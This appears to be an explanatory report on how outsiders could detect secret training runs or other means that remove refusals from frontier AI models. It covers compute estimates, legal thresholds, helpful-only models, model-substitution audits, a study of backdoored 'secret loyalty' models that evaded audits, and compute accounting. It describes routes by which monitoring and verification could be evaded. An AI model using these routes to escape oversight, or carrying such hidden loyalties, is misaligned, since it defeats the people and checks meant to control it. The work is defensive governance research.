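# Detecting undisclosed training runs that remove safeguards from frontier AI models

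## What would have to be noticed, and by whom

A company or state that controls one of the most capable AI models (a "frontier" model) could secretly train a version that refuses no request. Researchers in AI governance ask whether anyone outside the group responsible would find out, how, and how quickly. Their work borrows from computer security and from nuclear arms control, where inspectors have spent decades checking governments' claims about their weapons and materials.

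### Models, safeguards and scale

A frontier AI model is a network of simple processing units, and its output depends on the strengths of the connections between them. These strengths are numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, and the finished weights are saved as an ordinary computer file. Anyone with a copy can run the model or alter it.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the base model further, on chosen examples or by rewarding some outputs and penalizing others. Fine-tuning needs less computing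 power but a lot of human labor.

Developers also use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a weapon. These refusals are stored in the model's weights. When a company builds a product around a model, it may add separate filters that block harmful requests or answers. (ChatGPT is a product, and GPT-5 was a model inside it.) Someone who runs the weights on their own machines can leave out the filters and undo the refusals with a little more fine-tuning. The experiments collected in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) suggest that this is cheap. The result is an unrestricted variant, a version of a frontier model that has lost its safeguards or never had any. Developers often keep something close to one for their own testing, a "helpful-only" model without refusal training, so the existence of such a version does not prove wrongdoing.

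Two units describe scale. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and a training run's total FLOP measures how much computation it used. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing for AI, estimated that the largest run it then knew of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The H100-equivalent measures the capacity of any mix of chips as a number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI processor. One H100 can perform at most roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training achieves 40% of that, a run of Grok 4's size would occupy 100,000 H100s for nearly five months.

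Customers had received roughly 15 million H100-equivalents by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, and the 13 large American sites in its database accounted for about 2.5 million. More than four-fifths were therefore outside those sites. Epoch AI estimated the total from financial reports and analysts' figures, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

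### Why a secret variant would matter

Anyone who wants to seize a state today needs soldiers, officials and workers to go along, and their reluctance to follow illegal orders is a check on power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, argues that AI systems better than top human experts could remove this check. Leaders could replace people with AI systems loyal to them alone, developers could build in loyalties that nobody else can detect, and a few people could keep the best capabilities in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking for themselves. A secret unrestricted variant is most relevant to the last of these risks. If everyone else's model refuses to help plan a coup and the chief executive's copy does not, the executive has an advantage that others do not know to guard against. Forethought considers insiders the most significant threat here,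 especially senior executives, who may already have the necessary permissions or be able to demand them. However, the argument assumes capabilities far beyond those of April 2025, and a variant could replace a large workforce only if whoever controlled it had enough chips to run many copies.

### Undisclosed to whom

Whether a training run counts as undisclosed depends on who was told about it. If a developer trains a helpful-only model for safety tests, dozens of employees may use it every day, while an auditor examining the released product may never hear of it, a regulator may have one line about it in a confidential filing, and the public may know nothing. This can happen without anyone doing anything wrong. It would be more concerning if the developer's own employees did not know about the run either.

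The audiences have no fixed order from most to least informed. A foreign intelligence service can learn of a classified program that the state's own legislature has never heard of, and an employee can know of a run for months while the company's board does not. "Outsider" therefore has to mean anyone who is not party to the secret, including uninvolved colleagues, auditors, regulators, the public and other states.

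What can happen next also depends on which outsiders know. Where full publicity would be dangerous, Forethought wants developers to share information about capabilities, use and safeguards with a significant number of their own employees, officials in the executive, legislators from all major parties, and expert bodies such as independent auditors. That way, several people with different interests could each object. Forethought pointed out that in April 2025 no rule required developers to publicly disclose the capabilities of models they used internally.

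What has to be noticed is also somewhat ambiguous. A training run ends, but the weights it produces remain as a file, and each later use of that file again requires chips and electricity. An outsider who misses the run may still find the variant or its use. Any physical, digital, documentary or human evidence of either counts as a trace.

### Five premises

The claim that somebody would notice rests on five premises:

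1. The run, or the variant it produces, leaves a trace.
2. The trace reaches an outsider.
3. The outsider can tell it from ordinary work.
4. The outsider can report it, and others believe the report.
5. All of this happens in time to matter.

The claim is more fragile than it sounds because all five premises have to hold. If, for illustration, each premise has an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones do, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about one in three. With three independent routes to discovery, each with a one-in-three chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%. But it is doubtful that the routes are independent, since an executive who can pick the project's staff may also control its logs.

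Large projects are the most likely to leave traces. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* makes the standard argument that large-scale development needs physical chips, usually in big clusters and data centers, and that these are easier to monitor than data or algorithms, which people can copy. This argument is strong for pre-training but much weaker for a short fine-tuning run.

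How widely evidence of an undisclosed training run spreads depends on how many people and instruments are outside the group keeping it secret. Forethought expects the number of people to fall. Many AI researchers now need access to powerful models to do their jobs, but if AI systems take over AI research, a company's leaders might be the only humans with access to the best models.

The evidence is mixed on whether a secret training run can be told apart from ordinary work. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) shows that a power meter outside the chips can detect training hidden in a workload that the operator has declared as inference, meaning the everyday use of a finished model. For long training runs, its statistical test caught most of the hidden training within a day, and an inspector can check the test at any time without raising the rate of false alarms. The result applies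 to synchronous training, in which the chips work in step, and it depends on having a trustworthy meter in place. States that control their own data centers might also be able to blur the difference between training and inference, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

Inside a company, technical staff fine-tune models all the time for research, as Forethought notes, and any such job could in principle produce a model that departs from its intended rules. A researcher who asks for a model without guardrails may have a legitimate reason, such as measuring its dangerous capabilities. A colleague could therefore watch a run that removes safeguards and see no reason to ask about it.

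The same ambiguity weakens the eventual report. The accused can answer that the variant was a helpful-only model for testing, and a person without access to the weights, the logs or the project's instructions will struggle to disprove this. How soon the variant must be found depends largely on its purpose. When Forethought wrote, developers were already using models internally for months before release. It argues that a lag of months could become an enormous gap in capability once AI speeds up AI research. Discovering the variant after a year might therefore satisfy a court but be too late to prevent harm.

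### Three test cases

The premises fare differently depending on who wants the variant and what they start with. Three cases cover most of the range.

In Case A, a developer's executives order an unrestricted variant of the company's own model, and a small team makes it on the company's cluster. Plenty of people outside the project are close by, including the engineers who keep the cluster running, the security staff, the board and any auditor with access, but many of them work for the people they would have to report. An executive can also give respectable-sounding reasons for unmonitored access, and Forethought mentions productivity and legal liability as two that could succeed.

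In Case B, a state agency has a copy of a frontier model's weights and runs its own cluster. It may have obtained the copy by contract, compulsion or theft. From then on, the developer's staff and logs are of little help, because nothing further happens on the developer's machines. Officials inside the state are best placed to notice a training run, but secrecy rules may limit whom they can tell.

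In Case C, a state secretly builds an unrestricted frontier model from scratch. The state never trains the model to refuse requests, so it has no refusals to remove, but it has to do all of the pre-training. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The state has to hide the chips, the power supply and the workforce for as long as the project lasts, mainly from other states.

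*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogs 28 verification mechanisms, grouped by target, and the groups match these cases fairly well. Mechanisms for declared organizations and declared chips apply to Case A, and those for covert projects apply to Case C. Case B can fall into either group, since other governments may know of an agency's cluster without knowing what runs on it, or may not know the cluster exists.

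### What a verifier has to establish

Unlike an outsider who stumbles on evidence, a standing system of checks needs a clear list of what to check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) supplies one, adapted from a framework of the International Atomic Energy Agency. It calls the party making a claim about its computing the prover and the party checking the claim the verifier. The prover, which can be a company or a government, declares which large clusters it owns and what it uses them for, preferably through technology that keeps the weights and code confidential. Chips and uses missing from the declaration are called undeclared.

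Baker and colleagues split the verifier's task into four subgoals. If the verifier achieves all four, it follows that the prover has not used large-scale computing to break the rules.

| Subgoal | What the verifier must establish | What a failure could mean here |
|---|---|---|
| 1.A | Declared uses are accurate | The prover reports a different job from the one that made the variant |
| 1.B | Declared uses comply with the rules | The prover reports the run truthfully, and nobody checks whether the resulting model still refuses anything |
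| 2.A | Known clusters have no other large-scale use | The run takes place on a declared cluster and appears in no report |
| 2.B | No hidden large-scale clusters exist | The run takes place on chips the verifier does not know about |

Case A could involve any of the first three rows. In Case B, the questions are the same as for a company if the agency has declared its cluster. Otherwise, the verifier must find the cluster first. Case C mainly involves hidden clusters, although a state could also try to use a cluster that others know about.

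The division into subgoals shows where a system of checks is weakest. A prover that wants to cheat needs to get past only one subgoal and will choose the one where discovery is least likely. The system's chance of catching a violation is therefore roughly that of its worst-guarded subgoal. Baker and colleagues note, however, that small violations under several subgoals could add up to a large one.

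Their framework, however, covers only "large-scale" computing, meaning thousands of high-end chips working for several months. Checking smaller uses would require more precise methods and more intrusion into ordinary computers. Case C is well above this threshold. In Cases A and B the expensive pre-training is already over, so the secret run can be far below it, and the variant may come into scope only when somebody runs it on thousands of chips. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI if the tools improve, but they concede that a frontier model might be dangerous even when deployed on a smaller scale. For small deployments, they see some promise in security features inside the chips and in devices that intercept data passing between chips. They expect less from employees and power sensors, because a small deployment needs few people and its electricity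 use can fall within the sensors' margin of error.

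## How large a trace safeguard removal leaves

Most proposals for monitoring AI training aim to catch pre-training, because the main worry was new and more capable models. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an early design in which AI chips occasionally save a copy of the weights in their memory. Inspectors would then check a sample of chips to confirm that the saved weights came from permitted training runs. Shavit says the scheme does not cover small-scale training, but acknowledges that fine-tuning an existing large model can also do substantial harm.

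Later work has mostly kept this focus. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* sets aside facilities too small for a large training run before considering how to check the rest. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend using limits on training compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. This is a reasonable way to find powerful models, but someone who wants to remove safeguards already has a powerful model, so the training can be tiny.

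### Estimating the size of a run

A short formula gives the approximate computation in a training run:

C ≈ 6ND

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the total in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters (the weights used to process each token), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, counted again each time the model goes through them. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active weight for each token. Predicting the next token uses each active weight in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Working out how each weight contributed to the error takes about twice as many, or 4N.

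Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) give the formula for "dense" models, which use every weight for every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, so N is much smaller than their total number of weights.

As an illustration, suppose somebody fine-tunes a model with 50 billion active parameters on 100 million tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁸ = 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

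At 40% of peak speed, or 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second each, 256 H100s would finish in about five minutes. Both inputs are assumptions, and the training set could easily be ten times larger or smaller. Training time grows in proportion to the data, so ten times the data would take about 50 minutes. This small amount of compute is consistent with the MAIAM experiments. Some variants of safeguard removal need no training run.

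A more ambitious project might redo all of the model's fine-tuning, perhaps to give it new loyalties or habits as well as to remove its refusals. If this took 3 × 10²² FLOP, a thousand times as much, it would be equivalent to training the same model on 100 billion tokens and would take the same 256 chips about 3.4 days. 6ND may undercount the computation in such a project, because models often generate some of their own training examples, which also takes computation. The European Commission tells developers to count this computation even for examples they discard, so if a model generates 100 samples and the developer keeps 10, all 100 count.

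Grok 4's training run is at the other extreme, at an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known run in September 2026 or later. The estimate is uncertain because it relies largely on vague public statements by xAI. Newer runs may well be larger, since training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The 256 chips would take about 155 years to complete a run of Grok 4's size.

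### Comparison with legal limits

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty with some of the lowest compute limits yet proposed. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models that uses more than 10²³ FLOP. Inspectors would have to approve in advance any run between 10²² FLOP and the relevant ban. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, both already law, use much higher thresholds to decide which models fall under their strictest rules.

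| Run or limit | FLOP | Time on 256 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Short removal run (illustrative) | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 5 minutes |
| Treaty draft: approval needed | 10²² | 27 hours |
| Thorough redo of fine-tuning (illustrative) | 3 × 10²² | 3.4 days |
| Treaty draft: ban on further training of existing models | 10²³ | 11 days |
| Treaty draft: ban on all training | 10²⁴ | 113 days |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | 3 years |
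| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | 31 years |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 155 years |

The short run uses less than 1/300 of the compute that would require approval under the treaty draft, and about 1/3,300 of the compute at which further training is banned. The thorough redo would need approval but would still be legal. Scher and colleagues chose these thresholds to stop AI systems from becoming more capable. They note that models trained with about 10²² FLOP have so far seemed innocuous. That is a good reason to leave small runs alone if the worry is new capabilities, but it doesn't show that a small change to an already dangerous model is safe.

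The European and Californian limits both apply to a model's cumulative training compute. In California, the total includes pre-training and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by reward) (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A variant of Grok 4 would therefore exceed both limits before anyone removed its safeguards. The short run that removes them would add less than one part in ten million to the total, and the European Commission accepts estimates that are off by up to 30%, so the total can't be used to tell whether the model still refuses requests.

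Some rules set a separate limit for modifications, but these limits are also high. According to the law firm Freshfields, the European guidelines make a company responsible for someone else's model if it modifies the model using more than a third of the original training compute. For Grok 4, that would be about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the company cannot estimate the original compute, the limit for the most powerful class of models is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP. The limit in SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, was a million times the compute of the short run. The bill would have covered fine-tuned versions of the largest models from 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

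Lawmakers could lower the limits, but the reduction would have to be very large. The European Commission estimates that one language model with only 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP to train, which is 2,500 times as much as the short run used. A limit low enough to catch the short run would also catch a great deal of harmless work by universities and small companies.

### People, files and electricity

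The table gives rough sizes for the traces a training run leaves besides computation. The figures for people and elapsed time are guesses, and the real numbers would depend on how much testing the group wanted to do.

| Trace | Short removal run | Thorough redo | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip time | 21 H100-hours | 21,000 H100-hours | 246 million H100-hours |
| Cost at rental prices | $42 | $42,000 | $490 million |
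| Electricity | 26 kWh | 26 MWh | 310 GWh |
| Training text | 0.4 GB | 400 GB | Far larger |
| Stored weights | 1–2 TB | 1–2 TB | Probably terabytes per copy |
| People | Fewer than ten | Tens | Hundreds |
| Elapsed time, with preparation | Days or weeks | Weeks or months | Many months |

Epoch AI estimated Grok 4's chip time, cost and electricity. Its estimates imply about $2 and 1.26 kWh per H100-hour, including cooling and other equipment, and the first two columns use the same rates. At these rates, the short run would use slightly less electricity than an average American household uses in a day, which Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts at about 29 kWh. No electricity meter for a whole data center could detect this. The thorough redo would draw about 330 kW for three and a half days, which might be noticeable at a small site but not at a large one.

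The training data takes up little storage, but its content could reveal what the run was for. At about four bytes per token, 100 million tokens fit on a memory stick. Somebody still has to collect or generate them, and a colleague who opened the file would learn much more from it than from a chart of chip usage.

The stored weights are the longest-lasting trace. If the model has a trillion parameters, each taking up one or two bytes, the variant is a file of one or two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The original model's file would be the same size, so somebody would have to test the variant, or know where it came from, to recognize it.

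Preparation matters most for elapsed time. A developer might spend weeks choosing data, five minutes computing, and weeks more checking that the variant works. Other people have more opportunity to notice the project during those weeks than during the run. The weeks are still short compared with pre-training, which Epoch AI expects to reach an economic limit of about nine months per run by around 2027.

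### Running the variant takes more than making it

The training run is only part of the trace, because a variant is of no use until somebody runs it. Processing a token takes about 2N operations, compared with 6N for training on it, so using the variant takes more computation than training it did once it has processed three times as many tokens as the training data contained. For the short run, this is 300 million tokens, or about 300,000 chatbot replies if each takes the roughly 100 trillion operations that Ostrovsky gives.

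How soon this happens depends on the number of copies. If each copy processes 50 tokens a second around the clock, a thousand copies would overtake the short run in 100 minutes and the thorough redo in about 70 days. A million copies, which might stand in for a large workforce, would overtake the short run in six seconds and the thorough redo in 100 minutes.

Running a million copies would also occupy at least 12,500 H100s, and probably several times more, since chips usually do less computation per second when they generate text than when they train. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centers with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents, but that finding clusters of under 100 chips might be quite difficult. A leader who wanted to replace soldiers and officials with AI, as in Forethought's coup scenarios, would therefore need an operation large enough that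 outsiders would have a fair chance of finding it.

This argument is much weaker if only a few people use the variant, for example to plan a coup or break into computer systems. Running a thousand copies might take only dozens of chips. Shavit also pointed out that people can copy a finished model's weights without being detected and run them on consumer chips, although today's largest models would need many of them.

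Large-scale use can also be hard to recognize at a company that already runs models for millions of customers. OpenAI divided its computing in 2025 about evenly between research and development and serving its products, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Someone watching only the chips would see a secret variant as a little more of the same work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls monitoring of inference critical to many policy goals but difficult, because the verifier has to know about all the inference taking place. Use also leaves a trace only after the variant exists, and the harm may already have begun by the time a million copies are running.

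### What this means for the three cases

In Case A, where executives use their own company's cluster, the run is a negligible share of the cluster's work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At the same useful speed per chip, that fleet could complete the short run in 0.04 seconds and the thorough redo in 43 seconds. Running a million copies would take 12,500 chips, or 0.7% of the fleet. Ostrovsky says that AI companies spend many times more computation on experiments and abandoned models than on final training runs, so one more short job is unlikely to stand out. Total chip use and electricity are therefore very weak evidence, and an outsider would have to rely mostly on detailed records and on people.

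In Case B, the state agency's cluster may be much smaller, but 1,000 H100s could still finish the short run in 75 seconds. Getting the weights may leave more evidence than modifying them. A contract or legal order involves people at the developer, and a thief has to move terabytes of data out of the company. The European Commission's AI Office expects developers of the most powerful models to report serious security breaches in which weights leave the company, though developers can report only the breaches they notice. If the agency runs the variant widely, it may have to buy more chips, and other governments could notice the purchase.

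Case C is different because the state has to pre-train a model. A training run the size of Grok 4's exceeds every limit in the table, and the whole project would use even more computing. Final training runs accounted for less than a quarter of the computing used for research and development at OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, according to figures that Ostrovsky presents. A state that copied published methods might need fewer experiments, however. It would also need skilled researchers, and Scher and colleagues think that probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier AI research. If several hundred of them moved to one secret project, former colleagues might notice.

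Some physical traces would spread beyond the site. xAI trained Grok 4 at a Memphis data center that ran on gas turbines. Ostrovsky reports that University of Tennessee researchers found a spike in nitrogen dioxide, an air pollutant, in nearby neighborhoods after the turbines arrived.

A state could shrink the project by accepting a less advanced model. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues describe as near the frontier in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a hundredth of what Grok 4 took. They also cite a trend in which the computation needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. If that continued for three years after Grok 4's release in July 2025, a state could train an equally capable model in nearly five months with about 3,700 H100s instead of 100,000. This is below the size that Scher and colleagues are confident intelligence services could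 find, although the model would probably be well behind the frontier by then.

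## Unrestricted variants made without a training run

A removal run that lasts only five minutes is still a training run, but someone can also make an unrestricted variant without a new run. A monitoring system that looks only for training will miss that variant, so detecting training runs and detecting unrestricted variants are separate tasks.

### Five ways to get a variant

Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, during training. A checkpoint from before refusal training has not yet been trained to refuse, so anyone who can load it already has an unrestricted variant. That variant may work poorly, because a model fresh from pre-training tends to continue a text instead of following instructions, and a checkpoint from partway through fine-tuning may lack some of the finished model's skills. Some safety work also starts before refusal training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra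 System Card* (2026), a safety report on the company's flagship model, attributes part of the model's better behavior to the composition of its pre-training data.

A helpful-only model made for safety tests is usually a better starting point, because it is recent and follows instructions. The developer has already produced it with approval, so a person who takes the file for another purpose does not start a new training run.

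Switching off the outer filters is even simpler, and developers do it routinely. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company tests for disallowed content without these filters to see how the model itself behaves. The resulting model is only partly unrestricted, because its trained refusals remain. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, with OpenAI's biological filters disabled. The model still refused the highest-level planning steps of a protein-design task, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

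An operator can also change the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) counts such prompts as part of an AI system because they strongly influence what it can do. New instructions alone probably achieve less than the other methods because the trained refusals remain. But the same weights can be stricter with some users than with others. For example, OpenAI trained Astra so that the company can make it refuse more for users flagged as high risk.

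Finally, researchers have removed refusals by editing a model's weights directly, without any training.

In Case A, the executives could use any of these methods. In Case B, the agency's copy of the weights comes without the outer filters, and the agency might also obtain a helpful-only version by contract or legal order. None of this helps the state in Case C, which has no finished model to start from.

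### Helpful-only models are ordinary

Large developers disclose that they keep helpful-only models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists three kinds of model tested for dangerous capabilities: several snapshots with broad safety training, several helpful-only snapshots, and the final release candidate. It describes the helpful-only snapshots as models whose "safeguards and other harmlessness training were removed". Anthropic based its assessment on the best score of any snapshot. In another check, Anthropic drew 1,000 test transcripts from a mixture of two partly trained snapshots, the final model, and a helpful-only model, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*.

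Developers have good reason to make unrestricted variants, because refusals hide what a model can do. On a 60-question test of practical biology, Astra answered 63% correctly. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. The model's real ability could lie anywhere between the two, and a version that does not refuse can narrow the range. OpenAI therefore reports results from a helpful-only version on tests of the most dangerous biological skills. Similarly, without safeguards, Claude Opus 4.8 did somewhat better than its predecessor on most of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, but with safeguards it did about as well.

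People outside the companies also use these versions. SecureBio tested a helpful-only GPT-5.6 Sol with no outer filters or learned refusals, which it calls "railfree", and later tested helpful-only checkpoints of Astra.

Less is known about how these companies use such versions outside testing. In April 2025, Stix and colleagues thought it plausible that companies would run their most advanced systems internally with incomplete safeguards, but found no public evidence either way. The system cards from 2026 show that helpful-only models exist and that testers use them, but published test scores can't rule out use by others.

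### The purpose problem

Suppose a developer's red team, employees who attack its models to find weaknesses, gets approval to make a helpful-only version of a model. The team runs the job on 256 chips for five minutes, saves a file of one or two terabytes, tests the model for two weeks and writes a report. Now suppose another team does the same with the same approval, data and code, but one member then copies the file to a server that isn't on any inventory.

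Until somebody makes the copy, no measurement of the chips, the electricity, the training data or the weights can tell the two runs apart, because they do not differ. This is a limit on technical evidence in general, and better instruments would not remove it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes the point more precisely:

odds of secret use after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | secret use) / P(evidence | testing)

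If the evidence is equally likely under both explanations, the fraction equals 1 and the odds don't change. For example, if one in 1,000 helpful-only runs leads to secret use, someone who knows every technical detail of a run should still put the chance of secret use at one in 1,000.

Finding a copy on an unlisted server makes secret use more likely. Suppose investigators would find one in 90% of secret cases and in 1% of honest ones, since engineers sometimes make backups or forget to register a machine. The ratio of these rates is 90, which raises the chance of secret use to about 8%. That would justify questions but not an accusation. These numbers are invented, but the honest explanation will often remain more likely as long as secret use is rare.

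The purpose can also change after the run. A red team might make the file for testing in March, and an executive might ask for a copy in June for another use. Everyone who worked on the run could still truthfully say that it was for testing. The same file can also serve both purposes at once.

Evidence of intent has to come mostly from people and documents: who asked for the version, what they told their colleagues, and whether the test plan required a copy on that server. A developer could make the investigator's job easier by requiring staff to keep helpful-only weights on listed machines and delete them by a set date. The investigator could then show that the copy broke the rule without having to prove intent.

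### Evidence that a variant leaves

| Source of the variant | File in use | Evidence that could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | An old file from the original training | Somebody loads or copies a file that few people still need |
| Helpful-only model | An approved test version | Use by people outside the test team, or after the tests end |
| Filters switched off | The released model | Changed settings, and requests that bypass the filters |
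| Different instructions | The released model | The text of the instructions |
| Direct edit | A new file | A file that matches no approved version |

The variants in the third and fourth rows use the same weights as the released model, so hardware that proves which weights are running would not detect them. Such proof would be more useful against a direct edit.

Copying the weights file may leave an entry in the developer's access records, and using it leaves more traces. Somebody has to load the weights onto chips and send requests, and the system may store the requests and the answers. Even if only a few people use the variant, each of them knows it answers questions that the public version refuses.

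In 2026, OpenAI tightened its internal controls on Astra in ways that could preserve some of this evidence. It encrypts checkpoints and restricts access to them. It also monitors all internal work in which the model uses tools, for example to run code, and alerts staff who can stop the work. OpenAI designed this monitoring mainly to catch misbehavior by the model, but it might also catch a person who uses a variant to break into computers. The monitoring is less reassuring in Case A, where the executives may have authority over the staff who receive the alerts, and it does not help in Case B.

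### Judging a model by its answers

Anyone who can send a model prompts can easily detect a complete loss of refusals. In a test by SecureBio, the released version of GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and correctly answered 99% of safe ones. If refusals are independent, the chance that this model refuses none of ten high-risk prompts is 0.34¹⁰, or about one in 50,000. Ten answers in a row would be strong evidence that something had changed.

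A secret variant would probably run on private machines, where outsiders can't send it prompts, while the public service would still refuse harmful requests. Outsiders might see the variant's output, such as malicious software, but would struggle to show which model wrote it.

A developer could also covertly serve the public a different model from the one it advertises, which computer scientists call model substitution. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes substitution as hard to detect because users typically see only the text of the answers and sometimes limited data on token probabilities. A dishonest provider can also take countermeasures against an audit.

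*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes a statistical test that compares the service with an authentic copy of the model on the tester's own machine. The tester gives both the same prompt, collects many answers from the authentic copy, scores all the answers on one scale and notes where the service's answer ranks. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so the ranks should spread evenly over many prompts. With 99 answers from the authentic copy and one from the service, each of the 100 positions has a 1% chance. If the ranks bunch together, the service is probably running a different model. The researchers tried the test on several kinds of change, including harmful fine-tuning, and found that it outperformed earlier detection methods when the number of queries was limited.

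The test is useful for models whose weights are public. For a closed model such as Astra, outsiders have no authentic copy unless the developer gives them one, and a dishonest developer could hand over the altered version. Comparing today's answers with last month's is a weak substitute, because developers keep updating their models. OpenAI warns that its scores for released models come from recent versions and may differ from the scores it published at launch. A positive result is also ambiguous, because the test is designed to detect compressed models too, and providers sometimes serve those to save money.

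Narrow changes are much harder to find than a complete loss of refusals. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three small open models (1.5 to 32 billion parameters) to encourage violence or sabotage in favor of one politician, but only when a user already held extreme views that would help that politician. Otherwise, the models were supposed to act as normal assistants. In conversations that met the condition, they encouraged violence or sabotage about 70% of the time.

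The researchers then audited the models by questioning them in five ways, collecting 30 answers for each method and model. When the auditor did not know which politician the model favored, all five methods found nothing, even if the auditor knew what kind of user triggered the behavior. When the auditor knew the politician, the highest success rate was 17%. Thirty failures are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 10%, so a more persistent auditor might have found something.

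Inspecting the training data worked better. The researchers mixed the malicious conversations into harmless ones in three proportions, and another AI model rated 100 random conversations from each mixture for how concerning they were. When 12.5% of the data was malicious, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating came from the malicious set. At 6.25% it was three of five, and at about 3% it was one of three. More than half of the malicious conversations in each sample probably received lower ratings, but Lamerton and Roger point out that finding one is enough to start an investigation. They caution that more sophisticated attacks might evade this kind of check.

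Inspecting training data does little to detect most of the variants in the table, because an old checkpoint, a direct edit, a disabled filter and a new set of instructions involve no new training data. A helpful-only model may involve new data, but an approved safety test could use exactly the same data.

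## Compute accounting and recognizing training on monitored chips

Investigators can use two technical methods to look for undeclared training. Compute accounting compares the uses an operator declares with everything its known chips could have done, which can reveal computation that is unaccounted for. Workload classification uses power, memory and similar readings to infer whether a chip is training a model. Neither method can show what the computation or training was for.

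### How compute accounting works

Suppose a verifier wants to check what an AI company did with 100,000 H100s over 90 days. The work has six steps:

1. The verifier makes an inventory of the chips and checks a random sample in person.
2. It estimates what the chips could have done. At 40% of peak speed, 100,000 H100s perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days.
3. The company declares its jobs, with the code, data and resulting weights for each.
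4. The verifier re-runs a random sample of the declared work to confirm that it produces the declared results.
5. It adds up the computation in the declared jobs and compares the sum with its estimate from step 2.
6. It works out how much undeclared computation could fit into the difference, allowing for errors in both totals.

If the declared jobs add up to 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 3.5% of the capacity is unaccounted for. The gap may be innocent, since chips break down, jobs crash and machines wait for data. The verifier can use repair records and power readings to explain part of it, but has to treat the rest as possible hidden use.

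Re-running everything would take as much computing as the company used, so the verifier checks a sample. For training, Baker and colleagues suggest picking two neighboring checkpoints at random, repeating the training between them and comparing the results. For inference, the verifier can regenerate the model's answers to a random sample of prompts. If 1% of the declared work is false, a random sample of 300 equal-sized pieces has about a 95% chance of including at least one false piece (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95).

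Small jobs are much harder to catch this way. The short removal run of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP would be about one ten-millionth of the company's computing, so the verifier would have to re-run 95% of all the work to have the same chance of reaching it. Drawing whole jobs at random, whatever their size, would help somewhat. If the company declares 5,000 jobs, a sample of 500 has a 10% chance of including any particular one. Neither kind of sampling can reach a job the company left out of its declaration, so the verifier also needs the totals.

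### Weight snapshots and training transcripts

This approach comes largely from Shavit's 2023 design, in which each chip copies the weights in its memory at random moments. The operator keeps the copy, and the chip keeps only a hash, a short code calculated from the copy. An inspector can read the hash, demand the copy, and recalculate its hash. If anyone has changed the copy, the two hashes will differ.

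A large model does not fit on one chip, so each snapshot contains only a slice of the weights. Even a slice has millions or billions of numbers, and it is practically impossible for two different training runs to arrive at the same ones. The operator must therefore explain each snapshot with a training transcript, a record of the data in order, the settings and the checkpoints. The verifier re-runs parts of the transcript on a "trusted cluster", a small set of chips that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside world. The operator's secrets stay inside the cluster, and the verifier learns only whether the transcript passed.

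The design also needs a directory of who owns each chip, because an operator could otherwise train on chips that inspectors don't know about. Inspectors pick chips from the directory at random, check their serial numbers, read the hashes and look for signs of tampering.

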